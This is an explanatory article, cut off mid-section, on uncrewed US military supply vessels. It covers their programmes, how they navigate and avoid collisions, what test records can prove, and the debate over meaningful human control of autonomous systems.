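# Autonomous Military Supply Vessels and Human Control

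## What autonomous supply vessels are and why armed forces want them

An autonomous supply vessel is a boat or ship that carries military cargo with nobody aboard and steers itself for at least part of the way. It is a type of uncrewed surface vessel (USV), a class that navies also want for scouting and attack. Supply versions range from low, half-submerged craft that carry a few tonnes of food, fuel or ammunition to ships that carry full-sized freight containers. In December 2026, most were still prototypes or purchase plans.

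Most public evidence about these vessels comes from the United States, whose armed forces post many of their requirements on open websites, and the programmes described below are all American. There is much less public evidence on cargo-carrying USVs in China, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Ukraine, but this does not mean that only the United States wants them.

### The supply problem

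If war breaks out in the western Pacific, the United States plans to put small units of marines and soldiers on scattered islands and coasts, within range of enemy missiles. These units would need food, water, fuel, ammunition, medical supplies and spare parts every few days or weeks. A large cargo ship or an airfield can easily handle that volume, but both are conspicuous targets, and losing a ship means losing the lives of its crew as well as the cargo.

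The US Army carries much of this burden because the other services rely on it for transport within a theatre of war, and it keeps its own fleet of landing craft and small cargo ships. That fleet shrank from 134 vessels in 2018 to about 70 in 2024, according to Military Times, which drew partly on a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. The share of vessels fit to do their job fell from more than 70% in 2020 to less than 40% in 2024. The 2024 figures imply that fewer than 30 vessels were ready for work at any given time.

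Some of this was the Army's own doing. Around 2019 it considered giving up its watercraft altogether, and then changed its mind. It has since activated a new watercraft company in Japan, begun to pull stored vessels out of reserve and contracted for two commercial offshore support vessels, which Army mariners crew. All of these measures need trained sailors, and the Army has few. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Autonomous Resupply Vessel (ARV)*, a call for proposals that closed in June 2026, gives the reliance on a small group of senior enlisted mariners as one of the fleet's weaknesses, alongside its age and its lack of carrying capacity. (The Defense Innovation Unit is the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for military use.)

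According to the same document, the Pentagon hopes that leaving the crew ashore will avoid risking sailors' lives and reduce the number of trained mariners it needs. It also hopes that many cheap, dispersed vessels will be harder for an enemy to target than a few valuable ones.

The first of these gains is real, but it covers only the crossing, because people still have to meet the vessel and unload it. The second is easy to overstate, because part of the work moves ashore and part goes to people who were never sailors. *12th LLB Marines Train with ALPV, Enhance Autonomous Logistics Capabilities* (Bobrowski, 2025) describes the seamanship that ten marines had to learn when they trained with an early supply craft at Naha, in Okinawa, in January 2025. They coordinated with the port and with safety boats, tied up the craft, and checked it before and after each run. They were also preparing for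 a six-week course in handling small boats, so that they could unload the craft in places without a harbour. One of them, a heavy equipment mechanic, had barely been on a small boat before the programme began.

The Pentagon has not published a price for any of the dedicated supply craft. The nearest figure is about $40 million each for a larger and faster navy vessel, which is a high price for a vessel that commanders are supposed to be willing to lose.

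### Remote control, autonomy and command

Under remote control, a person elsewhere steers the vessel and controls its engines through a communications link, guided by camera pictures, radar and instrument readings. This works only while the link does. In autonomous operation, software aboard chooses the course and speed within its orders, without a person approving each action. Those orders might consist of a destination, waypoints (positions to pass through on the way) and limits on where the vessel may go. A person can change them during the voyage if a message gets through.

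One vessel normally has both modes. The Army's planned craft is meant to cross the ocean and avoid other ships by itself, then come under remote control for its final approach. The marines at Naha similarly learned to set a route for their craft through mission-planning software, which works from anywhere in the world, and to steer it directly with a hand-held or fixed control while they could see it.

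A remote operations centre is a site, usually ashore, where people monitor uncrewed vessels and can steer them. Major General Gavin Gardner, who commands the Army's 8th Theater Sustainment Command in Hawaii, told reporters in 2026 that the plan was to run future supply vessels from the command's headquarters. The vessels would work out of ports as far apart as South Korea and Australia, several thousand miles from their operators.

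Command and control is broader than steering. It is the authority to direct forces, together with the people, procedures and links through which commanders exercise it. A corporal at a console may be able to turn the rudder but have no authority to send the vessel through a strait. That authority may belong to an officer who never uses a console and sees the vessel only as a symbol on a map with an expected time of arrival.

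### The American programmes

The supply craft furthest along in development is the Marine Corps' Autonomous Low-Profile Vessel (ALPV), which sits so low in the water that little of it is visible to radar or the eye. Leidos designed the first version. According to Defense Daily, two were being tested out of Okinawa in May 2025 and two more were on the way. In early 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit sought a successor with more capacity. Its call for proposals, *Autonomous Low Profile Vessel (ALPV)*, closed on 16 March.

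The new boat must carry at least 18,000 pounds (about 8 tonnes) of any kind of military supply, including bulk liquids. Six standard military crates of 3,000 pounds each would meet the weight requirement. The boat must travel 1,000 to 2,000 nautical miles fully loaded in sea state 5 (waves of roughly 2.5 to 4 metres) and be able to wait offshore for up to four days if the recipients are not ready. It should deliver from pier to pier, ship to ship and ship to shore. The ability to land on a beach and back off unaided is desirable but not required. Between voyages, the boat travels by road on a trailer.

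On 16 November 2026 the shipbuilder Saronic announced that it had won a prototype agreement to build its own ALPV. The company's statement, published by Seapower Magazine as *Saronic Awarded DIU Contract to Deliver Autonomous Low Profile Vessel* (2026), gives no cargo weight, range, speed or price, and has an artist's impression instead of a photograph. Saronic does report 350,000 nautical miles and 55,000 hours of operation for its autonomy software, but *Saronic to develop autonomous logistics vessel for US Marine Corps* (Bahtic, 2026) makes clear that this total comes from the company's range of vessels. It is therefore evidence about the software, but little guide to how this hull will behave in surf with eight tonnes aboard. The agreement also supports the Marine Corps' planning for how to staff and operate the boat and train people on it, so those questions are still open. If the prototype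 succeeds, the Pentagon may award a production contract without another competition.

The Army's counterpart is the small autonomous resupply vessel, or ARV-S. It is a bigger craft that must carry at least two standard twenty-foot shipping containers, each weighing up to 26.5 short tons (24 tonnes) if the design allows. It must be able to make a round trip of 1,600 nautical miles. The Army sets no minimum speed, but wants the speed that makes the vessel cheapest to build and most fuel-efficient per ton delivered. Designers may convert an existing crewed vessel or build a new one, and must be able to show a prototype on the water within twelve months of an award. As of early December 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have announced an award.

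The Army has not been entirely consistent about what it wants. The ARV-S is meant to deliver two containers to beaches with no port facilities. Gardner spoke of a fleet of 30 to 100 vessels, each carrying eight to ten containers, that would make routine runs between ports and leave the beaches to crewed landing craft. He hoped to have a first vessel for testing in Hawaii the following summer. The "S" in ARV-S stands for small, so the general may have had a larger sister vessel in mind. The difference matters for human control because an uncrewed ship is much easier to bring into a known harbour than onto an unmarked beach.

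The Navy's programme is the largest and the hardest to define. The Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) is a family of ships that carry their equipment in containers, so one hull can take sensors, weapons or cargo. Defense-Aerospace's *Solicitation Calls for Scalable USVs Ready for Mass Production in 18 Months* describes an earlier plan, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which included a high-capacity version with room for four forty-foot containers. In March 2026 the Navy replaced that plan with a standing marketplace from which military buyers can order approved designs, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy creating new marketplace for maritime drones* (2026). In September the Navy ordered 30 vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic, with the first due before the end of fiscal year 2027. Their average price is $40 million, according to Military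 Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026).

Those 30 ships are fast, and supply was not the main reason for buying them. The Navy's senior officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, has described the work of medium USVs as scouting, screening and striking. Logistics became a more explicit part of the programme on 7 July 2026, when the Navy said in a notice that it would request prototypes of "high-capacity MUSV solutions used for logistics support" (quoted in Washington Technology's *Navy teases next step in key drone boat program*, 2026). The target date for the request was 1 August, according to Fabey's *US Navy intends to release a MUSV request for prototype proposal*. The Navy seems to have missed that date, because ExecutiveBiz's *5 Navy MUSV Updates GovCons Can't Afford to Miss* (2026) still described the request as a plan in late August.

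The Navy then issued a call for "Phase II" vessels, which it updated on 23 September. DefenseScoop's *Navy prepares to add new sea drones and vendors to online marketplace* (2026) lists the call's requirements, which do not mention logistics. The call may still be the July request under another name, because its announcement repeats a sentence of the July notice word for word and the Navy said that the call replaced a document it had earlier promised. The specification has also moved towards freight. Phase I asked for a 25-ton load at 25 knots, whereas Phase II asks for two containers of 24 tonnes each and, according to the programme's acting head, does not require high speed. The Navy does not seem to have issued a separate solicitation for a logistics MUSV by December, and it is unclear whether it still intends to.

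| Vessel | Minimum cargo | Range or endurance | Speed | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPV, 2026 version | 18,000 lb (about 8 tonnes) | 1,000 to 2,000 nautical miles | At least 12 knots | Saronic building a prototype | Defense Innovation Unit |
| ARV-S | Two 20-foot containers | 1,600 nautical miles, round trip | No minimum | No award announced | Defense Innovation Unit |
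| MUSV, Phase I | 25 tons | 2,500 nautical miles | 25 knots | 30 vessels on order | Military Times |
| MUSV, Phase II | Two 20-foot containers of 24 tonnes each | At least 10 days without a crew | No high-speed requirement | Call for proposals issued | DefenseScoop |

In November 2026, the software company Neya Systems won a $5.9 million contract for a fuel delivery system that combines uncrewed boats and uncrewed ground vehicles, all fitted with extra fuel tanks, according to Seapower Magazine's *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract* (2026). US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and their equipment around the world, is looking at autonomous merchant ships that it might hire when needed. *TRANSCOM Signals Interest in Dual-Use Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Host, 2026) reports that so far the command has only invited companies and universities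 to study the idea with it over about two years.

### An example voyage

Suppose a vessel of the ARV-S type has to take two containers to a unit on an island 800 nautical miles away and return. At an assumed speed of 12 knots, the minimum for the ALPV, the 1,600-mile round trip would take about 133 hours, or five and a half days, not counting time in port or on the beach. It would take 160 hours at 10 knots and 64 hours at 25 knots, the speed of the first MUSVs.

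A crane loads the containers at an ordinary pier, and people check the engines, fuel and lashings, which nobody can adjust once the vessel has sailed. The vessel then leaves port among tugs, ferries and pilot boats, and harbour staff expect somebody to answer the radio. It spends most of the voyage in open ocean, where there is little to hit but the machinery has to keep running without an engineer. The Army therefore wants duplicate systems that fail gradually and still let the vessel reach its destination.

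The vessel then enters a busy strait, where fishing boats do not follow the lanes that merchant ships use. Beyond the strait, it is out of contact for some hours, because an enemy is jamming its links or because it is keeping radio silence to avoid being found. During that time, its operators cannot send it any new information.

If the link returns in time, a remote operator takes over for the final approach and brings the vessel through shallow water to the beach. Unloading is awkward because a full container can weigh 24 tonnes and the beach has no crane. The Army has left it to bidders to propose a method, and the possibilities include helicopters and cargo drones. During unloading, the vessel lies still with soldiers around it, in a place that an enemy may be watching. It then returns, lighter, along the same 800-mile route through the strait. If the centre ashore works in eight-hour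 watches, about 17 operators will have taken charge of the vessel in turn by the time it ties up.

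## What a ship does when it sails itself

On the example voyage, software steers the vessel for most of the way, a remote operator steers it near the beach, and people on site do the manual work. "Autonomous" therefore describes only some stages of the voyage. It is more useful to ask who or what performs each of the ship's functions, such as keeping a lookout, choosing a course, moving the rudder and looking after the engines.

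### Autonomy by function

An automated system follows a fixed instruction, so a simple autopilot set to a westerly heading will keep steering west even if a cliff is ahead. Under remote control, a person elsewhere has to notice the cliff and turn the ship. In autonomous operation, software aboard the ship has to detect the cliff and steer away. One ship can combine all three. For example, an operator ashore might set the speed while software steers around traffic and a governor, a simple automatic device, keeps the engine turning at a constant rate.

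The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its treaties between 2018 and 2021:

1. Seafarers aboard run the ship with help from automated systems, some of which may work unsupervised at times.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers aboard can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship and nobody is aboard.
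4. The ship's own operating system makes decisions and determines its actions.

This scale does not separate where the people are from who makes the decisions. A ship that crosses an ocean under its own software, with a crew aboard ready to take over, arguably belongs in degree one, the same category as an ordinary freighter on autopilot.

The IMO's new safety code for autonomous cargo ships, the MASS Code, describes ships by their "modes of operation". Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), a ship may change mode between phases of a voyage. Its operating plan should state which functions are autonomous or remote, whether a person or software performs each one, who supervises it, and where those people are. Kasimatis, in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, expects autonomy to reach shipping function by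 function.

According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, it is unclear whether a remote operations centre must have human operators or could also be run by software. A ship controlled by software ashore would be both remote-controlled and autonomous.

The Code is for merchant ships, but its method also suits military ones. The table below applies it to the example voyage. Most entries are based on the Army's plan for its supply craft, in which the vessel crosses autonomously and is then controlled remotely during the approach. Remote control in port is an assumption.

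| Stage | Who or what steers | What people do | IMO degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Nobody | People on site load, lash and check | None |
| Leaving port | Remote operator | The operator also answers the radio | Three |
| Open ocean | Software | Operators monitor and can change the route | Four |
| Busy strait | Software | An operator watches, ready to take over | Four, or three after a takeover |
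| Hours without contact | Software | Nothing, until the link returns | Four |
| Final approach | Remote operator | Soldiers on the beach prepare to unload | Three |
| Unloading | Nobody | People on site move the containers | None |
| Return | Software, then a remote operator in port | Operators monitor whenever they have a link | Four, then three |

Degree four covers both time on the open ocean, when an operator can change the route at any moment, and the hours without contact, when nobody can. The two share a label, although the difference between them is the most important one in the table for human control.

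The MASS Code also sets limits on where and when a ship may operate. A ship's "operational envelope" is the set of conditions in which the whole ship can sail safely, including the sea area, weather, traffic and radio coverage. Each system aboard has its own limits, called its "operational design domain". Suppose spray blocks the cameras' view while the radar still works. The cameras are outside their domain, but the ship may still be inside its envelope and can carry on in what the Code calls a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, such as stopping.

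### From sensors to engines

*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (Arnaoot, 2025) divides the control of an autonomous ship into three layers, which gather information, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Each type of sensor has gaps that another has to fill. Radar finds ships and land several miles away but can miss small or non-metallic objects, such as wooden boats. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and gives a precise three-dimensional picture at shorter range, but heavy rain, fog and snow scatter the beam. Cameras help tell a buoy from a boat, but glare or spray can spoil the image. Larger ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). International rules require AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages, so many of the fishing boats in the strait may not carry it.

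The ship must also know its own position. It normally gets this from GPS, with an inertial navigation system as a check. The inertial system calculates position from the ship's accelerations and turns, so nobody can jam it, but its errors build up. Arnaoot cites drift rates of 0.1 to 1 nautical mile per hour. After six hours without GPS, the position could be wrong by 0.6 to 6 nautical miles, and the larger error could put a ship ashore in a narrow strait.

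The software next has to work out which signals come from the same object. A radar echo, a shape in the camera picture and an AIS broadcast might all come from one freighter, or from two ships close to each other. Sensor fusion combines the signals into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position, course and speed. A mistake at this stage affects every later step. For example, a tug towing a barge on a long cable produces two radar echoes with clear water between them, and software that treats them as separate ships may steer between them.

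Classification matters because the collision regulations (COLREGs) give different vessels different duties. A ship under engine power must normally keep clear of a boat that is fishing with nets or lines, but has no such duty towards a fishing boat on its way home. By day, a boat that is fishing must show two black cones, point to point, in its rigging. A camera must pick these out from a moving deck, and the software must allow for crews who forget to hoist them or never take them down.

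Once the software has its tracks, it predicts where each vessel will go, chooses a manoeuvre and sends commands to the rudder and engines. It then checks that the ship is turning, and repeats the cycle as new readings arrive. Arnaoot gives a simplified timing example: two boats approach head-on at 10 metres per second each, and a lidar detects the other boat at 100 metres. They would collide in five seconds, which Arnaoot halves to 2.5 as a safety margin. Measuring the other boat's speed takes two scans, or 0.4 seconds in total. The steering gear and engine take another second to respond, and an emergency stop takes one more. The total is 2.4 seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds within the limit.

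That example assumes a boat that can stop within ten metres. A supply vessel carrying two full containers would need far more room, so it cannot rely mainly on a last-second stop to avoid a collision. It has to detect other ships at long range and act minutes ahead.

Software can also fail, so Arnaoot proposes a second, simpler computer to monitor the main one. If the main computer stops sending data or gives dangerous commands, the backup cuts power to it and takes the vessel to the nearest safe point. Engineers could change the backup's software only by physically plugging into it, so an intruder who broke in over the radio link could not disable both computers.

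The engines need attention throughout. On a crewed ship, an engineer may hear a bearing start to fail, and can tighten a leaking pipe. An uncrewed ship has sensors for temperature, pressure and vibration, and its software can reduce power, start a spare pump or shut an engine down, but it cannot repair anything. The US Navy has therefore tested engines for long periods without maintenance. Four engine configurations for a planned large uncrewed ship each ran for 720 hours (30 days) with nobody allowed to touch them, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships. That is more than five times as long as the example voyage.

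### A crossing encounter

Suppose that the supply vessel is heading due north at 12 knots in open water. It detects a freighter 5 nautical miles to the east and 4.4 miles to the north, heading due west at 15 knots. From the supply vessel, the freighter seems to move 15 knots westward and 12 knots southward. Let **r** be the freighter's position relative to the supply vessel and **v** its relative velocity. If neither ship changes course or speed, the time to their closest approach is

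t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

and the distance between them at that moment is the length of **r** + **v**t. Here **r** = (5, 4.4) and **v** = (−15, −12), with east and north as the positive directions. The time is (75 + 52.8) / 369 = 0.346 hours, or just under 21 minutes. The closest distance is 0.31 nautical miles, about 580 metres, and the freighter passes in front.

The ships would miss each other, but by less than most officers would accept in open water. If the software has the freighter's course wrong by two degrees, they could pass as close as 0.17 miles or as far apart as 0.45.

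Under the COLREGs, when two ships under engine power are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. It should also avoid crossing in front of the other ship if circumstances allow. Here the supply vessel must give way, and the freighter must at first hold its course and speed. Suppose the software is set to keep at least one mile of clearance and is ready to act six minutes after it first detected the freighter. The table compares the vessel's options, assuming for simplicity that it can turn or slow down instantly.

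| Action after six minutes | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Time until closest approach | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0.31 | 15 minutes | Fails to give way |
| Turn 10° to starboard | 0.64 | 14 minutes | Too close, and hard for the freighter to notice |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.32 | 12 minutes | Clear, obvious and behind the freighter |
| Turn 30° to port | 0.55 | 21 minutes | Crosses in front of the freighter |
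| Slow to 6 knots | 1.67 | 16 minutes | Clear, but less obvious to the freighter |

The 30-degree turn to starboard is the best choice. Slowing down gives more room, but the freighter's officers need to know that the other ship has acted, and they would spot a turn more easily than a change of speed. The software would hold the new course until the freighter was safely past, then return the ship to its route.

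### Why good seamanship is hard to encode

Parts of the COLREGs translate easily into software. For instance, one vessel is overtaking another if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side). Other parts depend on judgement, such as the requirements to travel at a safe speed, give way early, and turn far enough for others to notice. Under Rule 2, obeying the other rules does not excuse a crew for neglecting a precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen. A ship may also depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

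This vagueness is deliberate, because a safe distance in the open ocean may be impossible to keep in a harbour. But a programmer has to choose a number or a way of calculating one. If the supply vessel had to keep one mile clear of other ships in a busy strait, it might swerve constantly or never get through. If its minimum were 300 metres everywhere, it would frighten freighter crews on the open sea, and some of them would take unexpected avoiding action.

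The timing is harder still for the ship that has the right of way. If the freighter in the example came from the left, it would have to give way, and the supply vessel would at first have to hold its course. The supply vessel could act once it became apparent that the freighter was not giving way, and would have to act once the freighter could no longer prevent a collision alone. The COLREGs do not define either moment in minutes or miles. If the software acts too early, it may turn the vessel into the path of a freighter that is just starting its own late turn. An officer on the bridge might call the freighter by radio, or judge from its earlier movements whether anyone there is paying attention.

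The crossing rule also applies to two ships at a time, so a vessel in a strait may have to hold its course for one ship and turn away from another at the same moment.

The COLREGs assume that ships can detect one another, but low-profile vessels like the Marine Corps' ALPV are shaped to avoid detection. A freighter's crew cannot give way to an ALPV they have not noticed, so it would be unwise to program the vessel to rely on its right of way. But if it turns aside every time, it may confuse crews who have noticed it.

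Some engineers write the regulations as explicit conditions, which other people can inspect but which may fail in a situation nobody foresaw. Others have a planner simulate many possible courses and score each for clearance, delay and rule-breaking. People must decide how much each of these counts. A third group trains a neural network on simulated encounters, which can learn to handle complicated traffic but whose choices are difficult to explain afterwards. The MASS Code recommends that software be transparent and explainable in all its decisions, which seems to favour explicit rules and planners over a network working alone.

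In 2026 the T38, a fast uncrewed boat, avoided several stationary and moving contacts on a long trip. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops*, the trial focused on passing other vessels safely, manoeuvring predictably and keeping an accurate picture of the surroundings. Seapower (2026) describes the result as a further demonstration that the boat's software complies with the COLREGs. The trial is fair evidence that the software can handle ordinary meetings in open water, but much weaker evidence that it can handle the harder case of a crowded strait, where it would have to predict whether a fishing boat ahead was about to turn.

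### Sea trials

An early American attempt at a self-sailing supply ship used a vessel designed for a crew. USNS *Apalachicola* is a fast catamaran that carries troops and equipment within a theatre of war. In 2022, before delivery, the Navy and its contractors fitted the ship with autonomy software and tested it in stages. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Conducts Unmanned Logistics Prototype Trials Aboard USNS Apalachicola* (2022) reports that by late July the ship had sailed between set points on its own, performed basic ship-handling, and switched between crewed and uncrewed control. Tests of night navigation, rougher weather and encounters under the COLREGs were still to come. The trials are usually said to have covered about 1,500 miles with people aboard, although NAVSEA's July account gives no figure. They showed that software could steer a large transport ship, but people were there to correct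 mistakes and look after the machinery.

The most relevant recent tests are those for the Navy's MUSV programme. In Phase I, in 2026, vessels had to detect and understand their surroundings, navigate by themselves under the COLREGs, and complete a long mission, according to the official release quoted in *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* (Harper, 2026). Harper gives no figures for the long mission. The Vanguard USA, a regional news site, cites Christopher Miller, the programme's acting head, as saying that each vessel had to run for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station. The figures are plausible, but they rest on this one report.

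If the figures are right, the average speed was about 14 knots, well below the 25 knots in the Phase I specification. The distance was less than a quarter of the example voyage. A single input could contain a long list of waypoints and instructions, so the test mainly shows that a vessel could carry out a plan without further input, not how well it would perform if the plan were wrong.

The reports differ slightly on how many companies passed. The Vanguard USA, citing USNI News, reports that the shipbuilder Birdon did not meet the requirements, whereas Military Times lists Birdon among seven companies that completed testing. Both could be right, since Birdon may have completed the testing without meeting the requirements.

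ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* reports that Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that runs on Leidos software, travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego in 2026. The voyage was longer than the example round trip, but it ended in a well-equipped American port. Sea Hunter's sister vessel, Seahawk, reached its waypoints without GPS during testing.

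The South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril tested their combined software on a 368-ton support vessel near Long Beach, California, with both countries' navies taking part. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that the demonstration included responses to system failures, which a quiet ocean crossing may never test. But it lasted only about three and a half hours, and staff ashore monitored it in real time.

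Richards argues in *Prototype Warfare* that a 2,500-mile voyage shows that the engineering works, but that the Navy must repeatedly send a vessel to sea with destroyers, logistics ships and marines to learn how commanders can use it when communications degrade.

### The California accidents of 2025

Two accidents happened during planned tests off California in the summer of 2025. Both involved small, fast boats made by BlackSea Technologies, an American company.

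On 23 June one of these boats was under tow when its engine started and it suddenly accelerated. It capsized the support boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. The captain was rescued unhurt. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the accident to "an inadvertent command" from someone taking part in the test.

In July, during a separate navy test, an uncrewed boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another uncrewed boat hit its starboard side at speed, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. The Maritime Executive judged from the footage that the stationary boat appeared to be Saronic's. A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told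 Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment.

Both accidents seem to have involved only basic points of seamanship. A boat should not start its engine under tow, and a moving vessel should avoid one that is lying still. It is unclear whether the moving boat in the July collision was avoiding obstacles by itself at the time, or whether it detected the other boat. The reported fault was in the connections between systems, where tests of each system alone could easily miss it.

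The towing accident is the more worrying one for supply vessels. An unexpected burst of power may do no harm at sea, but a supply vessel spends some of its time beside piers and on beaches, with people climbing over it to move heavy containers. Those people would need a reliable way to disable the engines on the spot, whatever commands arrive by radio.

### What test hours can prove

Manufacturers often present miles and hours as evidence that their software is safe. Simple statistics show how much a good record can establish. Suppose that collisions happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of no collisions in N hours is then e^(−λN). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

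e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

The upper bound is therefore about 3/N. If there has been one collision, the probability of seeing at most one is e^(−λN)(1 + λN). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of about 4.74/N.

The table applies these bounds to three records. The number of collisions in each is an assumption.

| Record | Hours | Upper bound with no collisions | Upper bound with one collision |
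|---|---|---|---|
| One MUSV Phase I endurance run | 26 | One per 9 hours | One per 5 hours |
| Leidos vessels and software | 14,000 | One per 4,700 hours | One per 3,000 hours |
| Saronic software | 55,000 | One per 18,300 hours | One per 11,600 hours |

The endurance run may have been a sensible test of engines and software, but it can reveal almost nothing about rare accidents. Even a vessel that collided with something every nine hours on average would have a 5% chance of completing the run without a collision.

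Saronic's 55,000 hours are much stronger evidence. If they included no collisions, the risk on a 133-hour supply voyage would probably be below 0.7%, or about one in 140. With one collision, that upper limit rises to about 1.1%. Even a risk this small could add up across a fleet. If 100 vessels, the top of the range that General Gardner suggested for the Army, each spent 4,000 hours a year at sea, a clean record of 55,000 hours would still be consistent with about 22 collisions a year. The true number could be far smaller, but the record alone isn't enough to show that.

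Saronic has not said how many collisions occurred during its 55,000 hours. According to Reuters, one of its boats was in the July 2025 accident, but it is unclear whether the total includes those hours. Saronic could also reasonably leave out an accident in which another company's boat apparently ran into its own. Any published safety record would need to specify which hours and accidents it counts, and list the times an operator stepped in just before an accident.

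Human help makes it much harder to judge how well a ship sails itself. MarineLink describes a test in which Saronic's Corsair boats covered more than 4,500 nautical miles, with more than 30 autonomous harbour transits and several long endurance runs. Operators ashore and on support craft worked throughout, so the test is evidence of how the boats and operators perform together, not of how a boat would perform with only its software after losing contact.

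Hours also vary in difficulty. Saronic's 350,000 miles in 55,000 hours is an average of 6.4 knots, compared with 14 knots for the 200,000 miles that Leidos reports. The slower average may reflect time spent waiting in one place, which the Corsair test included. An hour of drifting in empty water counts the same as an hour among fishing boats. The number of close encounters, sorted by type, would measure collision avoidance better. Software updates weaken the evidence further, because a new version may behave differently from the one that ran for most of the hours.

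The calculation also assumes that future waters will resemble test waters. In wartime, ships may sail without lights or AIS, and an enemy may broadcast false GPS signals. The enemy can also study how the software behaves. GovCIO Media & Research quotes the view that predictable decisions are critical for the Navy to trust autonomous vessels. Predictability also helps other ships' crews. But if a supply vessel always gives way to a boat on its starboard side, an enemy could use a few fishing boats to push it off its route or hold it in a strait for hours.

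## What meaningful human control requires

Testing can measure how often a vessel hits something, but not whether people control it. A vessel might cross an ocean without an accident and still do something its commander never wanted. The control missing in such a case is usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons that philosophers and engineers have since applied to cars, surgical robots and ships.

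### From weapons to other machines

An early source is *Killer Robots* (2013), in which Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, responded to its own government. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal.

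Both statements can be true if "human control" means only that somebody launched the aircraft. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* control over each attack, with three conditions. The people responsible must have enough information about the target and its surroundings, a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 considered it clearly not enough to set a mission's parameters in advance.

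That November the group took the phrase to United Nations talks in Geneva. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked at what point control ceases to be meaningful. The phrase spread without an agreed answer to that question. By 2016 campaigners were using it to define the weapons they opposed. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

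In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that people were shortening "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". The shorter phrase could refer to control over a whole weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. It is also ambiguous for a supply vessel, which doesn't carry out attacks. People could control each change of course, the whole voyage, or only the decision to use such vessels.

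Moyes (2016) drew on work with the researcher Heather Roff in *Key elements of meaningful human control*. Calvert (2025) reports in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that their list also covers the technology, which should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about what it does and where it will operate. People must be able to act in time, and someone must be accountable.

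### In the loop, on the loop and in command

A person is "in the loop" if the machine needs their approval before each act. A person "on the loop" watches the machine act by itself and can step in. Someone "out of the loop" cannot step in once the machine has started. On the example voyage, the operator is on the loop in the busy strait and out of the loop during the hours without contact.

Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's place in a process. They don't specify whether that person has useful information or time to act on it, so an operator can be in the loop without having meaningful control.

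In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) discuss a looser arrangement called "human-in-command", in which people decide only when and how to use a system. They consider it incompatible with meaningful human control because nobody controls the system's individual decisions after launch. By that standard, a vessel under radio silence is not under meaningful human control, however carefully its commander wrote the orders.

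Legal command is a status that gives someone authority and duties, whether or not they are controlling the vessel. A captain keeps it while asleep in a cabin, and an officer ashore could hold it with no working means of influencing the vessel.

The United States refers to human judgment rather than meaningful human control. A Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every attack, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Careful planning before launch might be enough. UNIDIR regarded "judgment" as a more passive term than "control". The directive is about the use of force, so it sets no standard for a boat that carries only water and rations.

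### Tracking and tracing

The most influential account of meaningful human control is by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's earlier theory of when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them. In that theory, a person must act through a process that responds to reasons, and the process must be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia fails the first condition if they see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but are unable to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to actions that people carry out through machines.

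Their first condition is **tracking**. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if things were different, and for a supply vessel it might include the following:

- If a boat with its nets out lay ahead, the vessel would recognise it and keep clear.
- If the water ahead were empty, the vessel would not swerve.
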